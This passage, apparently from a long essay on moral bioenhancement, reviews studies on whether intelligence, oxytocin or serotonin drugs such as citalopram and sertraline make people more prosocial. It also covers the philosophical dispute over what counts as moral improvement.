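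Self-interest can explain why the length of the game matters. Suppose each player uses one of two strategies. Defectors always defect, while cooperators cooperate until their partner defects and then defect from then on. In the longer game, which lasts four rounds on average, cooperating with a cooperator earns an average of 4 × 48 = 192 points, 67 more than the 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 from defecting. Cooperating with a defector loses 13 points, because the player earns 12 instead of 25 in the first round. Cooperation therefore earns more on average if more than 13 in 80 partners, or about 16%, are cooperators. In the shorter game, which lasts two rounds on average, cooperating with a cooperator gains only 21 points, so the share must be more than 13 in 34, or about 38%.

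Altruists would have much less reason to care how long the game lasts. A player who defects against a cooperator gains two points while the partner loses 36, so a player who valued her partner's points even a tenth as much as her own would not defect. The researchers also asked participants whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, and the two groups gave similar answers.

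Someone who cooperates because it benefits her is not altruistic in Persson and Savulescu's sense. She will stop when it no longer benefits her, and a person planning a catastrophe is not worried about losing future partners. Members of a terrorist group also need to cooperate with one another, and greater intelligence might make them better at it.

Games played only once are a better test of altruism, and their results are mixed. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) reviews experiments in which participants could give money to others or to a common fund. More intelligent participants gave less in some experiments and more in others, and in a few there was no difference. Proto and colleagues describe an experiment from 2009 in which one player sent money to another, who could then send some back. In the first role, more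 intelligent players sent more. In the second, they returned more to generous partners and less to ungenerous ones. A purely selfish player would have returned nothing, so these players showed some of the sense of justice that Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen.

The effect may also depend on who the partner is. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about one another's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. If only some people took the intelligence pill and everyone knew who they were, cooperation between them and everyone else might also fall.

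### Giving, voting and crime

Elinder and Erixson provide better evidence about behaviour outside the laboratory. They linked the scores of 1.2 million Swedish men on an intelligence test the army gave them at 18 or 19 to official records from decades later. The records showed who had given at least 200 kronor (about $20) to a major charity between 2012 and 2015, who had voted in the 2009 European election, and whose household had owned a car that ran on electricity or another alternative fuel.

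More intelligent men were more likely to do all three. The researchers then compared 5,890 pairs of male twins, who had mostly grown up in the same homes and attended the same schools. The table shows how much more likely each behaviour was when intelligence was one standard deviation higher, about 15 IQ points.

| Behaviour | Among all men | Between twins |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 41% | 26% |
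| Voted | 30% | 11% |
| Had an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

Elinder and Erixson estimate that background explains almost half of the overall relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that the difference in car ownership between twins was not statistically significant in the final version of their study. Higher income did not explain the link between intelligence and giving. The researchers also surveyed 581 men and found that those one standard deviation higher in intelligence rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic.

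This is the best evidence for Harris, because people who give to charity usually get little back. But to offset a tenfold rise in the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, each person would have to become ten times less dangerous. A 26% rise in the likelihood of giving $20 to charity doesn't suggest a change that large. It is also very weak evidence about the few people who want to commit mass murder.

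Crime is closer to the behaviour that matters. Elinder and Erixson cite several studies that found less intelligent people are more likely to commit crimes. Taken at face value, this suggests that the pill would make the average buyer less dangerous. But crime records mostly cover offenders whom the police caught, and intelligent offenders may be better at avoiding capture. Most crimes are also nothing like a carefully planned attack with a new pathogen, which only a very able person could carry out.

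### Moral values

Evidence from surveys of people's values is less favourable to intelligence. Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, studied two samples of 463 and 857 people. Participants took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning and filled in a questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. In both samples, people with higher scores attached less importance to all six. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, describes the associations as modest.

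This result would count against Harris's view if it showed that intelligence weakens concern for others, but there are other explanations. The questionnaire measures moral intuitions, and people who reason more may rely on them less while still behaving well. More intelligent people might also be less likely to agree strongly with general statements. Harris could even welcome the result, since he thinks morality should depend on reasons rather than gut feelings.

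Other surveys have found more encouraging links. PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self directedness and benevolence* describes a study in which more intelligent people placed more value on benevolence, though only weakly. The link came entirely from crystallised intelligence (roughly, the knowledge a person has built up) and not from fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), which a pill would presumably improve first. In the Swedish results, however, the best predictors of giving and voting were scores for logical and verbal ability, which depend heavily on general intelligence.

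More intelligent people do not seem to favour one side of every moral dispute. In three studies, Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (*Bright mind, moral mind?*, 2019) found that intelligence was unrelated to whether people would sacrifice one person to save several.

What intelligent people come to value also seems to depend on where and how they live. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026) describes a study of parents in which intelligence strongly predicted a rejection of traditional norms among those who had been to college, and the link grew with years of schooling. More intelligent people also tend to trust others more, but PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting but early hardship cuts this benefit* reports that the effect is about half as large for people from disadvantaged backgrounds. The link is also weaker in poorer countries,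 according to the University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life*. One explanation is that intelligent people learn faster from their surroundings, and in some places they learn that trusting people is a mistake.

### What a pill would change

These surveys and records compare different people, while the condition concerns what happens when one person becomes more intelligent. Elinder and Erixson say that, as far as they know, nobody has found a feasible way to measure the causal effect of intelligence without bias. For example, growing up with lead pollution may damage both a child's intelligence and her behaviour. Across a population, low intelligence and bad behaviour would then go together even if neither caused the other. In that case, removing the lead would help with both, but a pill that raised only intelligence would not change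 behaviour. Any genes that influence both intelligence and character create the same problem. Twin comparisons remove only part of it, because one twin can have an illness or an influential friend that the other does not, and fraternal twins also differ genetically.

Another difficulty is that the Swedish men were mostly in their forties and fifties when the researchers measured their behaviour, so they had lived with their level of intelligence for decades. If intelligence made them more generous, it may have done so slowly, through what they read and the people they met. Someone who took a pill at forty would gain the extra ability at once, without those years of learning. The highest band in the Swedish test also began at an IQ of about 126, so the data provide little evidence about people far above that level.

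The best evidence would come from a trial that randomly gave people either an effective cognitive enhancer or a placebo and followed both groups for years. Researchers could measure how much participants gave away and how honest they were when they thought nobody was watching. But even a very large trial would probably include too few people with murderous intentions to show how the enhancer affects them.

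### Strength without self-control

Benson-Tilsen has also set out the arguments against human intelligence amplification, including that raising IQ alone could make people more capable without making them wiser. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult. She would be a disaster with the strength alone, but probably wouldn't do much damage if she also gained an adult's self-control.

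He replies to this kind of objection that "judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks", so more intelligence should help with them too. He thinks that even people's values depend on understanding, and that unusually insightful people often lay the groundwork for that understanding. Persuading the rest of the world to adopt better values is also hard, and he expects it to need more brainpower.

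This is a good answer to the claim that wisdom and intelligence are unrelated, and it doesn't require every buyer of the pill to become wise. A few people might work out better ideas that everyone else could then learn, much as most people today reject slavery without having thought of the arguments themselves. The answer is weaker for the malicious minority, who may understand what other people value and not care. It also leaves a problem of timing, because the pill would work before anyone had done the groundwork. A three-year-old acquires self-control over many years, among stronger adults who can stop her in the meantime, but there might be nobody able to stop the first very intelligent people.

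## What oxytocin does to trust and favouritism

If greater intelligence does not reliably improve people's motives, the condition needs something else that does. One early candidate was oxytocin, a hormone made in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. It acts on both the brain and the rest of the body. It plays a part in childbirth and breastfeeding, and in animals it also affects social behaviour. *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* (Nave, Camerer and McCullough, 2015) describes experiments in which researchers injected oxytocin into the brains of female rats and voles. The rats began to mother orphaned pups, and the voles formed attachments to particular mates.

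Savulescu and his co-authors have credited oxytocin with promoting trust, trustworthiness, empathy and generosity, as Budić, Galjak and Rakić note in *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* (2021). Empathy is half of what Persson and Savulescu mean by altruism, so a safe drug that increased it would be a good start. Oxytocin also seemed easy to use because researchers could give it as a nasal spray.

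### How the spray is supposed to reach the brain

The lining of the brain's blood vessels keeps most large molecules out of the brain. Researchers who use the spray assume that oxytocin can get past this barrier from the nose. According to Nave and colleagues, most of them justified the assumption by citing a single experiment from 2002. That experiment tested vasopressin, a similar molecule, rather than oxytocin, and Nave and colleagues knew of no independent replication.

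There was little evidence about oxytocin itself. In two small studies of macaques, the spray raised the level of oxytocin in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. In a third, the spray did not raise it, but a nebuliser, the device people with asthma use, did. The only such experiment on humans compared three people who took oxytocin with one who didn't. The level in the three people's spinal fluid rose after 75 minutes but not after 45, about when most researchers run their behavioural tests.

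If researchers randomly assign people to oxytocin or a placebo and the two groups behave differently, oxytocin is still probably the cause, whatever route it took. But if the groups behave alike, researchers can't easily tell whether oxytocin has no effect on that behaviour or never reached the brain.

### The trust game

Most of the interest in oxytocin and trust goes back to an experiment that Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues reported in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005). They gave healthy male students in Zurich either 24 international units of oxytocin, in six puffs, or a placebo spray that lacked only the hormone. Fifty minutes later, the students played an anonymous game for money.

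An investor and a trustee each start with 12 units. The investor can send the trustee 0, 4, 8 or 12 units, and the experimenter triples whatever he sends. The trustee then decides how much to send back, if anything. If the investor sends all 12 units, the trustee has 48, and returning 24 would leave both players with twice what they started with. But the trustee can keep everything, and a selfish one would, since the two never play each other again. The amount the investor sends therefore measures his trust. Each investor made four such decisions, with four different trustees, and did not learn what any of them returned until the end.

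Of the 29 investors who took oxytocin, 13 (45%) showed the maximum level of trust, compared with 6 of the 29 (21%) who took the placebo. On average, the oxytocin group sent 17% more. Kosfeld and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.029. This means chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.058, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

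To test whether investors sent more because oxytocin made them readier to take risks of any kind, Kosfeld and colleagues gave another 61 men the same choices without a trustee. A random mechanism decided how much came back, with the same odds that investors faced in the real game. Men on oxytocin and men on the placebo both sent 7.5 units on average. Oxytocin didn't make investors in the real game expect trustees to return more, either. The researchers suggest that it made investors less averse to the possibility of betrayal.

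The trustees are more relevant to moral enhancement, because they were the ones who could treat another person well or badly. Trustees who had taken oxytocin sent back no more than those on the placebo did. If oxytocin made people more altruistic or fairer, they should have sent back more. Kosfeld and colleagues conclude that oxytocin does not increase a general inclination to help others.

Investors also gained little from greater trust, because trustees returned only slightly more than investors had sent them. When an investor sent all 12 units, the experimenter added 24, and the trustee kept nearly all of those 24. Kosfeld and colleagues warn that selfish people could misuse oxytocin to make others trust them and then exploit that trust.

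### Favouring one's own group

The psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues tested whether oxytocin makes people friendlier to everyone or only to their own group. *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011) describes five experiments in which Dutch men took either oxytocin or a placebo. National Geographic's *No love for outsiders* puts the number of volunteers at 280. One of the methods was an implicit association test, in which the men used two keys to sort words and Dutch, German or Arab names. Someone probably favours the Dutch if they sort faster when pleasant words share a key with Dutch names than when they share one with foreign names.

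In the last two experiments, the men could save five nameless people by sacrificing one man with either a typical Dutch name or a foreign one (Arab in the fourth experiment, German in the fifth). Scientific American reports that men who had taken oxytocin sacrificed fewer Dutchmen than men on the placebo did, but no more foreigners. Across all five experiments, De Dreu and his colleagues found that oxytocin increased the men's favouritism towards their own group and, to a lesser extent, made them think worse of outsiders.

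The men in the last two experiments spared more people and harmed nobody extra, so one could call them kinder. But sparing a Dutchman meant letting five other people die, and the men did not give the same protection to a man called Ahmed or Helmut.

This is a serious problem for Persson and Savulescu because in-group bias is one of the main things they want to reduce. Specker and colleagues quote them complaining that people automatically register the race of everyone they meet, and hoping that biomedical means could "counter such natural tendencies". A drug that strengthened these tendencies would make people worse by Persson and Savulescu's own standard. It might also help groups such as Aum Shinrikyo to coordinate an attack. *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* (Zhang, Gross and colleagues, 2019) reports roughly this effect in the laboratory.

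A defender of oxytocin could reply that people should be taught to see all of humanity as their group, since stronger loyalty to the group would then be harmless. This might be true, but most of the moral improvement would then come from the teaching. The drug would make anyone the teaching failed to persuade more partial than before.

Other evidence suggests that oxytocin makes people favour their own group without turning them against outsiders. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* cites a meta-analysis by Van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg in which oxytocin increased people's trust in members of their own group and had no effect on their trust in anyone else.

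Critics of moral bioenhancement should not rely too heavily on De Dreu's results. If the 280 men were spread evenly over the five experiments, each experiment had about 56, or 28 per group, which is no larger than Kosfeld's sample. Anyone who doubts that oxytocin increases trust because the early studies were small should also doubt that it increases favouritism.

### Attempts to repeat the result

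Psychologists were slow to check the trust experiment. In *The Trouble with Oxytocin, Part I* (2013), McCullough found only five later studies that combined the spray with the trust game. Two years later, he, Nave and Camerer concluded that the original finding "has not replicated well". *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* counts six failed replications in their review. The three researchers also noted that studies linking trust to blood levels of oxytocin had measured the hormone unreliably, and that large genetic studies had found no consistent link between trust and variants of the relevant genes.

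Small samples explain much of the confusion. In *Statistical and methodological considerations for the interpretation of intranasal oxytocin studies* (2016), Walum, Waldman and Young estimated that the average study of healthy people had only a 16% chance of detecting a real effect, and that over 80% of the positive findings in the field were false. The second figure follows if most of the ideas researchers tested were wrong. If they tested 1,000 ideas and 70 were right, they would detect about 11 of the 70. At the usual 5% threshold, about 47 of the 930 wrong ideas would also produce positive findings, so 47 of the 58 positive findings, or 81%, would be false.

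Failures to find an effect are also less informative when samples are small, and journals publish fewer of them. *Revisiting non-significant effects of intranasal oxytocin using equivalence tests* covers 34 non-significant effects from one laboratory's unpublished data. In about three quarters of these cases, the data were too imprecise to show whether oxytocin did anything, and only much larger experiments could show this.

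The first large replication, *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020), came from a team that included Ernst Fehr, the senior researcher behind the 2005 experiment. The team registered its hypotheses with the journal in advance and tested 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp, using the original dose. Some of the men never met the other players. The rest first spent eight minutes at a table with seven others, because participants in the 2005 experiment had also sat together before the game and the team thought this contact might help oxytocin work.

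The researchers found no effect of oxytocin on trust, either after social contact or across all the men. Depending on the statistical assumptions, the data were 10 to 20 times more probable if oxytocin made no difference than if it did. The men's ordinary disposition to trust mattered much more. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on a trust questionnaire two weeks earlier sent about 1.2 units more.

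The next table, derived from the team's regression results, shows how many more units men sent on oxytocin than on the placebo, out of a possible 12.

| Participants | Never met the other players | Met them first |
|---|---|---|
| All 677 men | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| 316 with a high disposition to trust | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 332 with a low disposition to trust | +1.3 | −0.7 |

Among the men who never met the other players, only the less trusting half showed a statistically significant effect. They sent about 7 units on the placebo and 1.3 more on oxytocin, an increase of nearly a fifth. But the team had not predicted this, and had also tried dividing the men by their attitude to risk and by how selfish they were. The more ways researchers divide a sample, the more likely they are to find an effect by chance. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, their own account of the work, Declerck and her colleagues say the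 finding needs caution, and that the answer to whether oxytocin increases trust is "no" if one has to generalise across all people and situations.

Two later experiments tested whether oxytocin works better in less trusting men, and their results differed. Kroll, Schruers and colleagues, in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, repeated the 2005 experiment with 211 people, then added data from 321 of Declerck's participants. In the combined data, any effect was too small to interest most researchers. They also found no sign that oxytocin worked better in people who were less trusting to begin with.

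Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2026), in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, recruited 359 men, all of whom had scored low on a trust questionnaire. The men played in complete anonymity, and the researchers had registered their prediction in advance. Men who took oxytocin sent about 15% more than men who took the placebo. When the researchers added 219 similar men from an earlier study, the figure rose to 16.9%. The 15% is the safer estimate because the combined figure includes earlier data, which had suggested the idea.

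These two results may be compatible. Kroll and colleagues set out to replicate an experiment in which the players sat together beforehand, and in Declerck's data social contact eliminated the effect on less trusting men. A sample of 211 also contains only about a hundred people of below-average trust, which may be too few to detect a difference of 15%. The evidence as of late 2026 suggests that oxytocin does not make people in general more trusting by any useful amount, but probably does make less trusting men somewhat more willing to risk money on an anonymous stranger. Fehr and Declerck worked on both studies that support the finding about less trusting men, so a replication by an independent team would be valuable. According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, nobody yet knows why oxytocin has this effect or whether it also occurs in women.

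### What a requirement could rest on

If a regulator wanted to make all buyers of the intelligence pill take oxytocin too, the best available evidence would be the 15% rise in the amount that less trusting men sent. Nobody knows how that relates to the chance that a person will try to cause a catastrophe. But even if oxytocin lowered that chance by 15% in everybody, the yearly risk in the earlier model with ten million capable people would fall only from 63% to 57%.

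The effect might also wear off long before it was needed. Kosfeld's participants played the game less than an hour after a single dose, and the later trust-game experiments did not test whether the change lasts either. In a survey on moral bioenhancement, Budić and colleagues asked 337 people in Serbia to imagine a school bully who takes an oxytocin-based pill every day for four weeks and is more empathetic for months afterwards. No trust-game experiment comes close to showing that such a pill is possible. A buyer who became more intelligent for life would presumably have to keep taking the spray for life, and somebody would have to check that he did.

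The regulator would also have to decide who should take the spray. More trusting buyers would apparently get no benefit, but they are identified by questionnaire, so anyone who wanted to avoid the spray could claim to trust people. Other differences between people may matter too. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, describes a study in which a dose increased donations among people who had suffered more adversity as children. *Oxytocin Facilitates Social Learning by Promoting Conformity to Trusted Individuals* mentions an experiment in which women, but not men, became less forgiving of unfair treatment after taking oxytocin. These findings may be more false positives, but if they are real, a uniform dose would make some buyers worse.

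Even a large, lasting and universal increase in trust would not amount to moral enhancement. Trusting someone means expecting him to behave well, or accepting the risk that he won't, and neither requires any concern for his welfare. More trust might help societies cooperate, which is the indirect benefit Bostrom has in mind, but it can also do harm. Staff at a laboratory storing dangerous viruses ought to be suspicious of a colleague who asks for a sample without a good reason, and a terrorist group would benefit from recruits who trust its leader. The buyers who worry Persson and Savulescu are in the position of the trustee, with power over other people and only their own motives to stop them from abusing it. Oxytocin did not make Kosfeld's trustees more generous.

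## Serotonin drugs, other interventions and the dispute over what counts as moral improvement

The oxytocin experiments mostly measured trust, but the condition concerns how people treat others who are at their mercy. Serotonin research is more relevant, because in one experiment volunteers could earn money by giving a stranger electric shocks.

Serotonin is a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. A cell releases it into the synapse, the narrow gap between that cell and the next, and then takes it back up. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as citalopram, escitalopram and sertraline, block this reuptake, so the serotonin acts for longer. Doctors prescribe them for depression and other disorders. Researchers can temporarily lower a volunteer's serotonin by depriving the brain of tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin.

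*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) cites a meta-analysis of 175 samples, with over 6,500 people, in which lower serotonin was associated with more aggression. To test whether low serotonin causes aggression, the psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues changed people's serotonin levels and observed their behavior.

### Punishing unfair offers

In 2008, Crockett's team gave 20 healthy volunteers a serotonin-lowering drink on one occasion and a placebo on another, without telling them which was which. After each drink, they played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

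The volunteers received offers of 45%, 30% or 20% of the total. Cressey reports in *Brain chemical serotonin helps us tolerate foul play* that they rejected about 65% of the lowest offers after the placebo and more than 80% when their serotonin was low. The drink made them more willing to lose money to punish someone, but did not change their mood or their opinion of what a fair offer would be.

This may not have made them morally worse. Anger at wrongs is part of the sense of justice that Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen, and a drug that raises serotonin might weaken it. Brain scans from a later experiment by Crockett's group, reported in *Serotonin modulates striatal responses to fairness and retaliation in humans*, suggest a less worrying explanation. In volunteers with low serotonin, one part of the striatum, a region that helps to process rewards, responded less to fair treatment,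 and another part responded more strongly when they punished someone. Perhaps they found revenge more rewarding and fairness less so.

Other researchers have found similar effects. *Acute tryptophan depletion in healthy subjects increases preferences for negative reciprocity* (Bengart, Gruendler and Vogt, 2021) reports that volunteers with low serotonin were more willing to meet expected aggression with aggression in a conflict game. Low serotonin may also weaken restraint. *Serotonin and Social Norms* describes an experiment in which players harvested points from a shared resource. Eight of the 16 volunteers with low serotonin used it up, compared with two of the other 16, and the low-serotonin group finished with fewer points.

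All these experiments lowered serotonin, whereas a moral enhancer would presumably raise it above its usual level, which may not have the opposite effect. Cerit, Schuur and colleagues (2015), in *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers*, gave 47 people either extra tryptophan (2.8 grams a day) or a placebo for six days. The supplement had no significant effect on how they played the ultimatum game, and the small difference between the groups was in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected.

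### Killing one person to save five

In a 2010 study, Crockett's team raised volunteers' serotonin with a single dose of citalopram. The same volunteers, 24 according to NEJM Clinician, also took a placebo and atomoxetine, which acts on a different brain chemical, each on a separate occasion. They then judged dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others.

In the best-known dilemma of this kind, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one version, you can pull a switch that diverts it towards a single worker. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

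On citalopram, people were less willing to approve of direct, violent harm such as pushing the man, but their judgements about less personal harm, such as pulling the switch, did not change. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Siegel and Crockett add that the effect on the dilemmas came almost entirely from volunteers who scored high on an empathy questionnaire.

That would be a problem for the condition, since people with little empathy are among those whose motivations most need to change. In the earlier model, people whom the drug doesn't affect would pose as much danger as people who refuse treatment. But an even split of 24 volunteers puts only 12 in each group, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

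The result also has a less flattering explanation. Siegel and Crockett describe evidence that serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something bad. They also mention an experiment in which people in a bad mood were more likely to answer "no" whether they were asked if harming one person was permissible or if refraining was. If citalopram works similarly, it might make people reluctant to approve of anything unpleasant, including a necessary rescue.

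### Putting a price on pain

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, tested what people do when the harm is real. They gave 89 healthy volunteers either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo. Another 86 took either 150 mg of levodopa, which raises dopamine in the brain, or a placebo.

Each volunteer made 172 choices between a smaller sum of money with fewer electric shocks and a larger sum with more. The volunteer always kept the money, but in some choices an anonymous stranger would receive the shocks. The researchers adjusted the shocks so that everyone found them mildly painful. At the end they carried out one choice, which a computer picked at random, and nobody else learned what the volunteer had decided.

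The researchers described each person's choices with a number, κ, that measures aversion to harm. In simplified form, the value of switching to another option is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money and Δs is the number of extra shocks. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ close to 1 would pay a great deal to avoid a single shock. A person doesn't mind which option she gets when ΔV is zero, which happens when the extra money per shock equals κ/(1 − κ). The full model also gives losses more weight than gains. It correctly predicted about 85% of choices.

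| Average price per shock | Placebo | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| To oneself | 35p | 60p |
| To a stranger | 44p | 73p |

In the simplified formula, with money in pounds, the rise from 44p to 73p corresponds to an increase in κ from about 0.31 to 0.42. People on citalopram gave the stranger 35 fewer shocks on average over the whole experiment, and gave themselves 30 fewer. Lighter volunteers, who had received more of the drug relative to their weight, showed larger effects.

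This experiment makes it less likely that citalopram merely discourages action. Volunteers had to act to increase the shocks in some choices and to reduce them in others. A general reluctance to act would have made them leave more shocks in place when reducing them required action, but the researchers found that such reluctance could not explain the results.

It is less clear that citalopram made anyone more altruistic. Even on the placebo, people wanted more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. Citalopram raised both amounts by roughly 70%, so the stranger's pain mattered about as much relative to the volunteer's own as before. The drug seems to make pain matter more to people, whoever feels it. Potential victims might welcome that, but it isn't the concern for other people that Persson and Savulescu have in mind.

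The volunteers also had no wish to hurt the stranger. They wanted the money, and the shocks were a drawback. A terrorist wants to cause harm, and the experiment didn't test whether citalopram would weaken that desire.

People who took levodopa, by contrast, gave the stranger about ten more shocks than those on the placebo did, and they no longer wanted significantly more money to hurt the stranger than to hurt themselves. This effect was smaller and less certain than citalopram's, but it suggests that a drug can make healthy people slightly more selfish without their noticing that they feel any different.

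### What happens after a month

Hobbs, Murphy and colleagues (2020) provide some support from another team in *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition*. They gave 41 volunteers a single 20 mg dose of citalopram or a placebo. Those on citalopram cooperated more often in a prisoner's dilemma, by 20 percentage points, though the data were compatible with a difference of anywhere from 2 to 37 points.

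The effects of a single dose may be a poor guide to those of long-term use. Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, cite evidence that serotonin levels fall in the first week of treatment and rise over the next two. They gave 32 people 20 mg of escitalopram a day for about 26 days, and 34 others a placebo. Blood tests confirmed that people were taking the drug.

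Escitalopram had no detectable effect on moral judgement or on play in the ultimatum game. It made people less responsive to rewards and punishments in two learning tasks, which Langley and colleagues think may explain why many patients on SSRIs say their emotions feel blunted. It also caused sexual side effects.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest moral effect, and its tasks differed from Crockett's. Siegel and Crockett also mention a study in which people behaved less selfishly in a version of the prisoner's dilemma after two weeks on citalopram. But Langley's volunteers were healthy and had an average IQ above 110, so they resemble likely buyers of an intelligence pill more closely than depressed patients do. Nobody should require such people to take an SSRI for life because of how other people behaved a few hours after one dose.

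### Sertraline and violent offenders

*Reducing impulsivity in repeat violent offenders* describes an Australian pilot study in which 34 impulsive men with violent convictions started taking sertraline, an SSRI. Over three months, scores for anger fell by 63% and scores for assault by 51%. But only 20 of the men finished, and there was no placebo group. Some of them might have calmed down without the drug, and those who got no benefit may have been the ones who left.

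A much larger trial, ReINVEST, followed. The researchers write in The Independent that they screened 1,738 men between 2013 and 2021 and randomly assigned 630 to sertraline or a placebo. Academic Jobs reports that sertraline reduced repeat offences of domestic violence. The researchers set out to test violent reoffending in general, so a fall in one type of violence is weaker evidence than an overall fall would be. The result is still the most relevant to the condition so far, because it concerns real crimes by dangerous men.

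The men were dangerous because they were impulsive. Someone who spends two years preparing a pathogen is not acting on impulse, so a drug that helps men not to hit their wives in a rage might have no effect on that person.

### Whether the footbridge result was an improvement

Harris and his fellow bioethicist Sarah Chan think that if citalopram reliably made people refuse to push the man off the footbridge, it would be the opposite of a moral enhancement. Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, quote them as calling serotonin a "moral de-enhancer" that impairs judgement by "subjugating it to emotional instinct".

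Harris and Chan object, in part, that citalopram turns people against utilitarian answers. Utilitarians believe we should do whatever has the best consequences overall, so they prefer one death to five. Many other people believe that killing an innocent man is wrong even if it saves more lives, and they would think citalopram had improved the volunteers' judgement.

Kahane and Savulescu point out that even a utilitarian might welcome the change. Someone who finds it very hard to hurt others might let five people die rather than push a stranger in front of a trolley, but hardly anyone ever faces that choice. Since everyone has opportunities to hurt people, she may still do more good over a lifetime.

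They also argue that Harris and Chan's objection backfires. If raising serotonin makes moral judgement worse, lowering it should make it better, and researchers already know how to lower it. The complaint about emotion backfires too, because everyone's judgement already depends on serotonin. Evolution set its level without regard for morality, so the present level is unlikely to be the best one. Anyone who dislikes the effect of citalopram therefore seems to have a reason to favour a moral bioenhancement with the opposite effect.

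This is a good answer to the objection that altering serotonin is always wrong, but it does little to help a regulator decide whether to raise or lower it. The experiments suggest that lowering serotonin makes people more vengeful and less restrained. If raising it also impaired their judgement, the present level might be hard to improve on, even though nobody chose it.

Kahane and Savulescu reply that people differ, so a level that is best on average will be wrong for many individuals. To act on this, a regulator would have to find out who needs more serotonin and who needs less, but Langley and colleagues say brain serotonin cannot be measured reliably in a living person without an invasive procedure. The same change can also affect people differently. *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions* describes an experiment with 73 volunteers in which low serotonin increased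 guilt in very empathic people and annoyance in people with psychopathic traits when they imagined scenes of unjust harm.

Harris and Chan also ask whether Schuringa, the passenger who overpowered a terrorist on a plane, would have done so if he had been more averse to harming others. Kahane and Savulescu answer that the other passengers stayed in their seats because they were afraid, not because they thought it wrong to attack a terrorist. The experiment was about harming innocent people, which is different. They add that citalopram did not affect people with low empathy, and Schuringa may have been one of them. But the terrorist may also have had low empathy, in which case the drug would not have stopped him either.

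### Losing good reactions along with bad ones

Harris worries more generally that a drug may remove valuable reactions along with harmful ones. He draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued that resentment is part of holding other people responsible for what they do. A woman who felt nothing when her business partner cheated their customers would hardly be morally better than most people, even if she was calmer.

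Citalopram's effect on behavior in the ultimatum game is a possible example. Someone who accepts every unfair offer is easy to get along with, but if everyone did so, greedy players would have no reason to offer more. Similarly, Streicher, Register and colleagues (2025), in *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, mention that misplaced empathy for an abuser can prevent a person from dealing with the abuse.

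In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas (2011) defends changing emotions directly. He imagines a judge who grew up among racists and knows that the feelings he acquired as a child still make him harsher towards African-American defendants. A drug would reduce his bias. Harris would rather correct the false beliefs behind such feelings, but Douglas cites evidence that people can have a strong unconscious bias without holding many racist beliefs. He compares this bias to a fear of spiders, which therapists can reduce through gradual exposure without teaching the patient anything new about spiders.

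Douglas concludes that Harris has shown only that changing emotions directly is sometimes wrong, but he admits that the worry about making people morally worse could become a more serious objection with further argument. One such argument is that James is an unusually easy case. He knows exactly which reaction he wants to lose and when it does harm, while a regulator who gave the same drug to every buyer of the intelligence pill would not know either of these things.

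### Defects that nearly everyone recognises

A government could avoid some of these disputes by treating only traits that every reasonable moral outlook condemns. Socialists and libertarians disagree about what people owe the poor, but both condemn sadism, racial prejudice and impulsive violence. Weakness of will and a severe lack of empathy would also qualify. The criminal law already works in much the same way, since it punishes people for stealing but not for giving nothing to charity.

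Neither reluctance nor willingness to push a man off a footbridge would be on the list. A government that followed this rule could not use the 2010 result to justify giving anyone citalopram or lowering anyone's serotonin, but it could use evidence that sertraline reduces domestic violence.

The rule limits what a programme may aim to change, but it doesn't ensure that a treatment changes nothing else. People can agree that impulsive violence is bad and still disagree about a drug that also makes patients accept mistreatment. Some widely recognised defects, such as being unable to see how one's actions affect people far away, are partly failures of understanding, so the intelligence pill alone might help with those.

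### Psychedelics, brain stimulation and other candidates

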